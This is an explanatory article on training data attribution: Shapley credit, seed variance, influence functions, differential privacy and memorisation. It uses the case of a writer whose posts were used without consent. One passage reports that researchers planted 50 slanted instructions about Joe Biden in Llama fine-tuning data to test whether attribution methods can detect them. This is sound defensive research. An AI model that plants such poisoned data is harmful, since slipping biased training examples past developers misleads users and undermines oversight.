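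Responsibility scores don't always sum to 1 either. Suppose a model can produce an answer only if it has trained on an essay and at least one of two glossaries. The essay's responsibility is 1 and each glossary's is one half, for a total of 2. The Shapley shares are two thirds for the essay and one sixth for each glossary, for a total of 1.

Shapley payments create an incentive to copy, though. If the forum posts the text three times, each of the four versions is worth 0.2, so the forum collects 0.6 and the writer 0.2. A payment scheme would have to identify the copies and decide who owns them before calculating shares. A positive share also doesn't show that the model needed the source. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical models, which each receive Shapley credit even though either could replace the other.

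For withdrawal, the useful measure is the effect of removing everything the request covers. If the company removes only the writer's post, the probability of the sentence stays at 0.9. If it also removes the forum's copy, the probability falls to 0.1. Measuring each request separately would give strange results. If the writer withdrew first and the forum a month later, the company would record no effect for the writer and 0.8 for the forum. It could also refuse both requests because neither would make a difference alone, even though granting both would lower the probability by 0.8. A withdrawal based only on lack of consent doesn't depend on these measurements.

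### The average model and this model

The example assumed that each training set leads to one definite probability. In practice, repeated runs differ because each one starts from random parameters and processes the data in a random order. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), three runs that differed only in random seed all instilled the same behaviour, but its measured strengths were 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

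Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show how this limits any prediction about retraining. Let f be the behaviour of a model retrained on changed data, and let p be an attribution method's prediction of f. The average squared error has two parts:

average of (p − f)² = (p − average f)² + variance of f

The reducible error is (p − average f)², which a better method can bring to zero. The variance of f is irreducible because it comes from random choices in training that no method can predict from the data.

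Suppose that without the writer's posts, half of all training runs give the sentence a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.6. The best prediction is the average, 0.4. It has no reducible error, but it misses every run by 0.2, so the irreducible squared error is 0.04. A method that predicts 0.5 adds a reducible squared error of 0.01.

Most attribution methods estimate how much the posts would change the models that a training procedure produces on average, but the writer's complaint is about one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom define single-model attribution to address this case. It keeps the original starting parameters and data order and sets the weight of the posts to zero, so any difference in the resulting model comes from the posts. The irreducible error is then zero, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. The OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues had a similar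 design.

Single-model attribution is harder than estimating the data's effect on the training procedure. Averaging perfect single-model results over many seeds would give the effect on the procedure, but that average does not reveal what happened in any one run. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, says that researchers commonly confuse the two problems. It adds that data seen later in training has a larger influence, which matters only when the order is fixed.

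Attributions can differ greatly between training runs with different seeds. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports single-model attributions for language models with 86 million parameters. Between runs, rankings of the same blocks of training data had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as chance would predict. These models are small, but the result is a reason not to use one run to explain another.

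Averaging over seeds is still defensible, because the company might well have used a different seed if it had never collected the posts, and an effect that depends on one seed looks more like an accident than a contribution. The average suits a payment scheme that covers many versions of a model. But if the writer asks why this chatbot gave this answer, the average is a poor explanation because it is taken over models that nobody ever used.

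### Effects that appear only after many runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the randomness of training as part of what attribution should explain. Because of this randomness, a training set leads to a distribution of possible models. The paper defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without that example.

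Random variation between training runs helps explain why earlier researchers often found that attribution methods could not predict leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small neural network on concrete-strength data, then retrained it with one example left out at a time. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. When they averaged both over hundreds of seeds, it approached 90%. The method detected a real effect, but it was far smaller than the variation between runs.

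As a rough example, suppose the probability of the sentence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one of the writer's posts raises it by 0.001 on average. The company would need about 80,000 runs with the post and 80,000 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. If all 40 posts together raised the probability by 0.01, it would need about 800 runs of each kind. No company will pretrain a large model that many times. Attribution to any single source also gets harder as the training set grows, as Dai and Gifford (2024) found for images in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*.

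Attribution scores also contain noise, for instance when a method uses random shortcuts to save computation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this from training noise and describes the common remedy of averaging over several attribution runs and several training runs. As an example of current practice, the paper cites five retrainings for each training subset. That can be enough when the subsets differ by a large share of the data, but it is far too few to measure the effect of one blog post.

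Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose that with the posts every run gives the sentence a probability of 0.5, while without them half the runs give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average effect of the posts is zero, even though they change what every model does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore also measure the change in variance and how far the whole distribution moves (the Wasserstein distance). In two small networks, they ranked random subsets of the training data by the effect of keeping only that subset. Of the subsets in the top tenth by average effect, only 8% in one network and 11% in the other were also in the top tenth by effect on the variance, about what chance would produce. The overlap with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance was 47% and 54%.

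### Telling two sets of models apart

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) gives another reason not to rely on averages. Suppose removing a steady training example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing an erratic one raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average gain is the same. A developer who retrains once should remove the steady example, because removing the erratic one will probably achieve nothing, but a developer who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the erratic one.

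One definition measures a training example's influence by how easily an observer could tell the models that training might produce with the example from those it might produce without it. The observer sees how a model behaves on the query and must decide whether its training data included the example. As in membership inference, catching more real cases means accepting more false alarms, so a full description of influence is a curve showing the best achievable trade-off between the two.

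Panda and colleagues argue that training consists of so many small, similar steps that the curve approaches a standard shape, which a single score can describe. The score is the distance between two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. At a score of 0, an observer who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms detects 5% of true cases, which is no better than guessing. At the same false alarm rate, the observer detects about 26% of true cases at a score of 1 and about 91% at a score of 3. The sign of the score shows the direction of the effect.

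Measuring the score directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run. At many points during training, it compares the gradients for the query with those for batches of data that include or exclude the example. These comparisons are not independent because they come from the same run, and the algorithm reduces this problem by subtracting the signal from an auxiliary model. It also tries many thresholds and keeps the largest score, which will tend to exaggerate weak effects.

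Researchers tested f-INE on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top 20% of examples by f-INE score contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. The f-INE scores also varied much less over three training runs than the LESS scores. The test shows that f-INE can find a coordinated set of examples in fine-tuning data, which is much easier than measuring the effect of one person's posts in pretraining.

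Under this definition, the score depends on both the data's effect and how much results vary between training runs, which creates a problem for complaints. If the posts raise the probability of a sentence by 0.1 on average and the standard deviation across runs is 0.1, the score is 1. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the same effect gives a score of 5. A company with a noisier training process could therefore report that everyone's data had less influence. Comparing two runs with the same random choices avoids this problem, but only the company has the data and records to do it.

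## Why one person's effect shrinks as the training set grows

Even if a company repeated its training run with the same random choices, it would probably find that the writer's posts had little effect, because they make up so little of the corpus. A simple average shows why. If N people have an average height of m, removing a person of height x changes the average by (m − x)/(N − 1), which is zero if that person is of average height. Removing someone 10 cm taller than average lowers the average of 101 people by 0.1 cm, but the average of a million people by only 0.00001 cm.

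*Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a similar rule for trained models. It compares the performance of models trained with and without an example, and takes the average difference over training sets of size k:

average contribution ≈ c / k^α

Both c and α depend on the example. Ten times as much data cuts an example's contribution to a tenth if α is 1, but only to about a third if α is 0.5. Some examples therefore keep a noticeable effect in much larger training sets than others do.

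### Removing a source without retraining

Checking this in a generative model would normally require training a new model for every source. In their 2024 study, Dai and Gifford avoided that by using an ensemble of separately trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise and removing some of it. At each step, the ensemble averages its members' predictions.

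Each source has a code of zeros and ones, with one digit per model, and a model trains on the source only if its digit is 1. With four models, six sources could have the codes 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the source with the code 1100 means dropping models 1 and 2. Neither remaining model has trained on that source, but at least one of them has trained on each of the other five. This works whenever the codes are all different and have the same number of ones. An ensemble of 22 models has 705,432 possible codes with eleven ones, so 22 training runs can stand in for hundreds of thousands of runs that each leave out one source.

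The researchers then generate the picture again from the same random noise. Any difference comes from the removal, but the removal also leaves fewer models in the ensemble. Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, tested the method on seven of the ten handwritten digits, treating all images of a digit as one source. When they removed the digit that a picture showed, the new picture showed a different digit 93% of the time. When they removed another digit, the new picture still showed a different digit from the original 43% of the time. They could not tell how much of that was due to the missing data and how much to having only four of seven models left.

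The 2024 study also compared the method with real retraining, using 384 training images and 385 retrained models. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, the researchers checked whether the eight most influential training images included any of the eight that looked most similar. There was at least one match for 272 pictures with the ensemble and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore behave alike on average, but this doesn't show that they pick the same images.

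### Counterfactual radius and unattributable samples

Removing each source in turn produces a set of alternative pictures. The counterfactual radius is the largest distance between the original picture and any of these alternatives. If the radius is zero, the picture would have been the same whichever single source was missing. Dai and Gifford call such a picture an unattributable sample.

The researchers trained 23 ensembles on images of digits, clothing, celebrity faces and artworks, and on small photographs, with between 256 and 162,770 training images. In most ensembles each image was a separate source, and in the others a source was all the images of one celebrity or all the works by one artist. The average radius fell as the training set grew. Extending the trend to 100 million images gives a radius of about 7 on their scale, a difference they consider imperceptible.

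That extrapolation goes about 600 times beyond the largest training set tested, and the larger sets also contained different kinds of pictures. The trend was very clear when distance was measured pixel by pixel (p < 10⁻⁸). It was less clear on four other measures designed to follow visual similarity more closely, with p-values of 0.0002, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.14.

Dai and Gifford found that few generated samples were unattributable, meaning that they stayed exactly the same whichever source was removed. For this test, they trained a separate ensemble to draw digits in pure black and white, because an image with continuous shades will almost always change slightly somewhere. They randomly divided 59,984 training digits into 190 sources of about 316 digits each. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (0.4%) were unattributable. Each removal took out only about two of the 20 models, a milder change than losing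 half the ensemble.

They also tested whether a training image that looks like the output had influenced it. With small training sets, removing the most similar image usually changed the output more than removing most other images did. With large sets, the most similar image's rank by this measure was close to random. Some digits generated by the ensemble trained on 8,192 images looked almost identical to a training image, yet removing that image made no visible difference. Presumably many other training digits could take its place, just as other web pages could stand in for one of the writer's posts.

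### Replacing the whole training set

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) went further and replaced every training image at once. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, they trained two diffusion models on separate sets of face photographs, then generated images from both starting with the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each model reproduced its own training images. With 100,000 per set, the two models generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either set. The sets had no photographs in common, but they may well have included some of the same people, because the collection has many pictures of each celebrity.

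Later experiments have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models* (2025) reports almost identical outputs from two models trained on 100,000 galaxy images each. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 30,000 faces per model were enough for similar outputs, even when the models had different architectures.

*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces produced similar outputs when they started from heavy noise, but different ones when they had only a little noise to remove. The fine detail of a picture may therefore depend more on the particular training images than its overall appearance does.

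Shared noise can also make models agree without much training data. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that two models trained on only 500 images each produced very similar pictures when both received the same random noise at every step. Dai and Gifford also reuse the original noise when they regenerate a picture, which may make all their radii smaller. This reuse can't easily explain why the radii fell as the training sets grew, because they did it at every training set size.

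### Dilution and forgetting in language models

For text, the best evidence comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Each text appeared a randomly chosen number of times, up to 256. In models with 8 billion parameters, memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. These models also memorised text after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion parameters, so a company that enlarges its model along with its corpus may offset some of the reduction in memorisation.

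Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When the researchers inserted them only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. The researchers recommend that developers dilute sensitive data in a larger corpus and place it early in training. Both steps reduce the risk of a leak, but they make it harder for someone who never consented to detect the use of their data.

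In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) directly measured the effect of a single passage. They trained 32 language models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens. Runs with the same seed were identical until update 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one sequence with a text containing a 194-token passage. Fifty updates later, models that had seen a given passage assigned it about 4% more probability per token than models that had seen a different one. This held for both prose passages and all eight seeds.

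By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Their test could have detected an effect as large as the original one for the first passage but not for the second, so some of the second passage's effect may have remained.

The models' parameters changed much more than their behaviour did. Inserting a passage into the training data shifted a model's final parameters 44% as far as changing the random seed did. Inserting random characters shifted them by nearly the same distance. Evidence that someone's data moved a model's parameters is therefore only weak evidence that it changed the model's answers.

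### Depending on everyone but on no one in particular

Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable samples may circumvent copyright standards, because a model could produce such a picture without access to any given training image. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that a plaintiff in US law must prove both that the model had access to the work and that the output is substantially similar to it. But a company that trained on a picture had access to it, even if the model would have produced the same output without it.

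Their test also removes only one source at a time, a limitation they acknowledge. A generated image of an 8 might not depend on any one of a thousand training images of an 8, but if all of them were removed, the model would probably not draw an 8 at all. The 93% result from their earlier experiment is evidence of this joint dependence. A group of artists may therefore be able to show a large effect even when none of its members can do so alone.

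*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) defines near access-freeness, a formal standard based on the idea that a model would have produced the output anyway. A model meets the standard if no output is much more probable than it would be under a "safe" model, such as one trained without the copyrighted work. The standard concerns only outputs, so a model whose parameters encoded its entire training set could still pass if it never produced anything too similar to that data.

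Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that copyright infringement doesn't depend on whether the output would have appeared anyway. Copyright law protects original expression but leaves others free to use ideas and facts, so a rule against all influence would forbid too much. The comparison can also miss copying. Suppose a model was trained not on work B but on work C, which contains original expression from B. Removing B from the corpus changes nothing, yet the output may still copy B's protected expression. The writer would be in this position if the company had trained only on the forum's copies of the posts.

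### Rare data

One person's data can keep a large effect when little else in the corpus resembles it. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman proposed an influential explanation, the long-tail account. Real data contains a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. A model can learn what a tabby cat looks like from thousands of photographs, and it could do without any one of them. If there is only one picture of a rare breed, the model may have to memorise it to recognise that breed later.

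Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then tested the account with a memorisation score, which *APEX* (2026) describes as a leave-one-out comparison:

memorisation score = Pr(correct label | trained with the example) − Pr(correct label | trained without it)

If a model labels the rare picture correctly in 95% of runs that include it and 15% of runs that don't, the score is 0.80. High scores were concentrated among unusual or difficult examples. A high score doesn't make an example valuable, though. A mislabelled picture can also have one, because a model is unlikely to predict the wrong label unless it has memorised it.

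More recent measurements support the account. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained an image classifier with a penalty that prevented memorisation, on a dataset with very few images in some categories. The classifier failed to learn categories with fewer than 80 training images. In larger categories, the penalty sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A penalty this strong may also interfere with other learning, so 80 is not a general threshold.

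### Repeated data

Repetition also strengthens memorisation. Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies into training data and then tried to recover personal details from the models. When a biography appeared 16 times, their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could identify a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt supplied most of the person's other details. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name.

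However, each copy may have little effect of its own, as with the writer's post and the forum's copy. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) raises the same possibility for self-influence, which is how much training on an example changes the model's loss on that example.

If the writer expresses a common opinion about a popular film, it would probably leave no individual trace. An unusual phrase that appears in all 40 posts, or a fact found nowhere else, is more likely to leave one.

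### Limiting influence by design

Differential privacy limits each unit's effect deliberately, including the effect of rare data. Let A be the training procedure, and let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in one unit. For every possible event E, such as the finished model completing a particular private sentence, the guarantee requires:

Pr(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ

The same must hold with S and S′ exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that developers usually provide this guarantee by changing the training updates. If an example's gradient exceeds a fixed length, they shorten it to limit the example's contribution to an update. They then add random noise to hide whether the example contributed.

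VaultGemma, the Google model with this kind of guarantee, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one sequence can make an event at most about 7.4 times as likely. For example, it could raise a probability of one in a million to about 7.4 in a million.

The writer's posts fill at least about 40 sequences. Adding those sequences one at a time could multiply the probability by up to 7.4 at every step, so the values of ε add up:

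| Sequences added | Total ε | Largest possible factor | Limit on a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.00074% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 12 | 163,000 | 16% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | None |
| 40 | 80 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | None |

The table leaves out δ, which also grows with the group. For seven or more sequences, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. Because this is a worst-case bound, the model may still protect the writer well in practice, but the writer can't rely on the guarantee for the posts as a whole.

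One post can count as several units because the guarantee treats each repeat separately. Sinha and McKenna report that a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Packing text into sequences can also split a post in two.

If the guarantee did cover everything by one person, it could weaken that person's claim to credit. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes a definition by Livni and colleagues under which no credit is ever owed for the inputs to a differentially private algorithm. A company could then train on the writer's posts without permission and owe no credit under that definition, though the lack of consent would remain.

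### What the protection costs

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters. At its release in 2025, Sinha and McKenna described it as the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The added noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation. The finished model also scores well below Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and closer to GPT-2, a model from 2019:

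| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. The large loss on TriviaQA fits the long-tail account, because many trivia answers appear in only a few documents.

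Sinha and McKenna ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples and found no memorisation in the model trained with differential privacy. They detected some in every Gemma model trained without it.

Applying the protection only during fine-tuning is less demanding, but it also lowers the model's performance. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured this on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With an ε of 3, the score of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, and that of Gemma 2 2B from 0.87 to 0.79. Relaxing ε to 8 recovered at most about 0.02. Private fine-tuning also wouldn't help the writer, because the company used the posts in pretraining, and protection added later doesn't erase what the model has already memorised.

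## How influence functions estimate an effect without retraining

Retraining without the writer's posts would measure their effect directly, but no company will do that for every source in its corpus. Influence functions apply calculus to the finished model to estimate the result of that retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much one unusual observation could change an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning, and most attribution methods now used on language models descend from that work.

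### Adding a little weight

Training searches for the parameters, θ, that give the lowest average loss over n examples. Suppose a developer gives one example, z, a little extra weight, ε. Training then has to minimise a slightly different total:

average loss(θ) + ε × loss on z(θ)

At the original best parameters, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The total is no longer zero at those parameters, so the best parameters shift to where it is zero again.

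How far they move depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the way. The Hessian, H, records this. It is a square table with one row and one column for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which one parameter's gradient changes as another parameter increases. A small move Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ. The new minimum is where this change cancels the extra gradient, so HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives:

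Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a change in the gradient into the move that would produce it. To find the effect on a query, one multiplies each parameter's move by the query's gradient for that parameter and adds up the results (a dot product). Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

change in the query's loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(query) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

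If the result is positive, removing the example would make the query's output less likely, so the example supported that output.

Multiplying a post's gradient by the inverse Hessian divides it by the curvature of the average loss. Suppose the gradient is 1 for each of two parameters that don't interact, and the curvature is 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The post then shifts them in proportion to 0.1 and 10, respectively. The first parameter moves less because changing it raises the loss on the rest of the training data more, which Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. This fits the earlier finding that rare data can keep a large effect, since a post that resembles thousands of others shifts the parameters in directions where those others provide resistance.

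The influence score also depends on the size of the example's own gradient, which shrinks as the model predicts the example more confidently. In the earlier four-token example, the gradient for the correct token's score was −0.56, but at a probability of 0.99 it would be only −0.01. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists as a known problem that influence functions rank an example as uninfluential when the model predicts it confidently. A claimant's post could therefore score near zero even though the model has memorised it almost perfectly.

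### The mean of four numbers

The simplest case has a single parameter, θ, which is the model's prediction for every example. Let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on a number x be ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4.

At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10, or −6. The curvature of the loss is 1, so H is 1. Extra weight ε on the 10 therefore moves the parameter by about 6ε. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −¼, so the formula predicts a move of −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would give the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

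The exact answer for any weight is θ = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). The influence function approximates this curve with a straight line that matches its slope at ε = 0, but the curve gets steeper on the way to −¼ because removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. The four examples together contribute four units of curvature, so the formula divides the removed example's gradient of 6 by four, which gives 1.5. Only three units remain after the removal, and dividing 6 by three gives the correct move of 2.

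As in the earlier example of average height, removing x from n numbers with mean m changes the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1). The influence function gives (m − x)/n, which is too small by 1/n of the true change, or 25% with four numbers. If the 10 were one of 100 numbers with a mean of 4, the estimated drop would be 0.06 and the true drop about 0.0606.

Estimating the effect on a query adds another approximation, because the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line too. Suppose the query is the model's loss on the number 1. When θ is 4, the loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the predicted change is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. At the true new mean of 2, the loss is 0.5, a change of −4. The two errors partly offset each other here, because the straight line overstates the drop in loss while the estimated change in θ, −1.5 instead of −2, understates it.

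*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for the missing curvature. In simple models, the correction divides the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the removed example's share of the curvature. Here h is ¼, so the corrected estimate is 1.5/0.75, or exactly 2. The correction is less complete for groups because it adds up effects estimated separately for each example. Removing both 3 and 10 gives a true mean of 1.5, but the ordinary formula gives 2.75 and the rescaled one about 2.33.

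When estimating a mean from a huge dataset, one person's share is so small that the error is negligible. But Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that in a model with at least as many parameters as training examples, a single example can supply much of the curvature in some directions, so a large corpus does not guarantee a negligible error.

### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the change in the training example's weight is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first two conditions. Koh and Liang used it to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deliberately leaving only four young children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted.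 The model made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. For one of these predictions, the four training children had the most influence, each 30 to 40 times as much as the next most influential patient.

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely, so the gradient is not zero to begin with. A large network also has many directions in which its parameters can move without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the formula would have to divide by zero. In other directions the curvature may be negative, which reverses the sign of the predicted move.

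The usual fix for zero curvature is damping, which adds a small constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a direction with no curvature gets a multiplier of 100 instead of an infinite one. To avoid negative curvature, researchers replace the Hessian, H, with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. G treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters, and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs, which is never negative for the usual losses. Practical estimates therefore use (G + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹, where λI is the damping. Deng and colleagues note that λ is hard to choose without a clear ground truth to check against, and that too small a value can make the estimates much worse.

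### What the repaired formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that these repairs change the thing being estimated. They compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while an influence function starts from the finished model.
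- Damping penalises any move away from the finished parameters.
- The finished model had not converged, so further training would change it even if nobody removed anything.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

In networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, most of the mismatch came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues call these gaps rather than errors because they come from estimating a different counterfactual. The straight-line approximation and the equation solving introduce true errors, but these were much smaller.

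They named that counterfactual the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimises:

average divergence from the finished model's predictions − (1/n) × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the finished parameters

The middle term pushes the model to predict z less well, while the other two discourage other changes to the model. For a language model, the divergence term amounts to training on the model's own predictions. In the four-token example, the target would be the model's existing probabilities for all four tokens instead of the single correct token.

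In the writer's case, the PBRF describes a chatbot that learned from the posts and then moved slightly away from them, with its other predictions held as steady as possible. The writer's complaint, however, concerns a chatbot that never had the posts. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still suitable for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and that it has an advantage over retraining an unfinished model because it leaves out the irrelevant effect of training for longer. That is reasonable for a developer cleaning a dataset, but it gives weaker support to a claim about what would have happened if the posts had been left out for lack of consent, because that claim depends on the model's history.

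Grosse, Bae and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They expect such local estimates to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex internal mechanisms or a reorganisation of how the model represents its inputs. If the posts contributed to an ability early in training, a small adjustment to the finished model might not reveal it. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the substitution by differentiating through the whole training run, but this requires replaying the run.

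Researchers still use the PBRF as a standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which extends influence estimates to groups of examples, compares them with the PBRF response instead of with retraining. Anyone relying on an attribution method should check whether its developers compared it with the PBRF or with retraining.

### The cost of the exact formula

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing only its product with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Repeating this step many times gives a good approximation of H⁻¹∇L(query). The same result can be used for every training example, so each example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product. The repetition is slow in large networks, and Grosse and colleagues say it can take thousands of steps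 for each query.

The training gradients are a separate expense. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing them for a whole corpus costs about as much as one pass of training over it, often more than $1 million for a language model. Storing them is also difficult. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 gigabytes. At that size, if the invented company's 4 trillion tokens made 4 billion sequences, their gradients would fill 64 exabytes.

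### Leaving out the curvature

The cheapest approach drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. This has a simple justification. A training step on z moves the parameters by the step size times −∇L(z), so it changes the query's loss by about:

−(step size) × ∇L(query) · ∇L(z)

If the loss gradients for a training example z and for the query point in the same direction, training on z makes the query's output more likely. A method called TracIn adds up the dot products of these gradients at several checkpoints saved during training.

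Without the Hessian, the estimate ignores how much the other training data limit changes to the model's parameters. Koh and Liang illustrate the difference with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, leaving out the Hessian makes every training image of a 7 appear to help the model recognise a given 7, and every 1 appear to hurt. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful, because they are so unlike the test image by the model's measure that training on them lowers its confidence that the image is a 7.

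### Factoring the curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, stores a compressed version of the curvature and treats each layer of the network separately. For one token, a layer's gradient is the product of two short lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC records how the inputs vary together and how the output gradients vary together, and assumes that the inputs and output gradients are independent of each other.

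A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature block has 2.56 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC approximates that block with two tables of 16 million entries each, and inverting the tables separately is enough to invert the approximation.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the actual curvature along each one. This adds 16 million stored numbers for the same layer, bringing the total to about three per weight in a square layer. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured curvature.

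Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They fitted the curvature once per model. For each query, they computed the gradient and divided it by the curvature, but they still had to compute the training gradients. They could compute fewer of these by searching only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential text with different wording. Alternatively, they could compress the gradients of many queries, hold them in memory together, and compute each training gradient once for all of them.

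The scores also break down by layer and by token in a training sequence. The token scores could help locate the passage in a post that influenced an answer, although each token's score also reflects the text around it. The study covered only one type of layer, a fraction of the pretraining data and the effects of pretraining. Even for an answer from a chat assistant, it calculated influences on the underlying pretrained model. A complaint about a chatbot would raise the same problem, because the chatbot was fine-tuned after the model was trained on the posts.

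### Shortening the gradients

If gradients are too long to store, a developer can shorten them by random projection, which replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers. Each number is a randomly weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. After scaling, the dot product of two short lists is close to the dot product of the original gradients.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds an attribution method on this idea. It treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values, which turns the network into something like a logistic regression with gradients as its inputs. It then projects those gradients, applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, and averages the results over several models. It sets small scores to zero and shrinks the rest.

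Park and colleagues trained each model in the average on a different random subset of the data, partly to handle duplicates. If the writer's post and the forum's copy are both in the corpus, some subsets will contain only one of them, which makes that one's effect easier to see. This requires several extra training runs, though checkpoints from a single run can replace them and take less compute.

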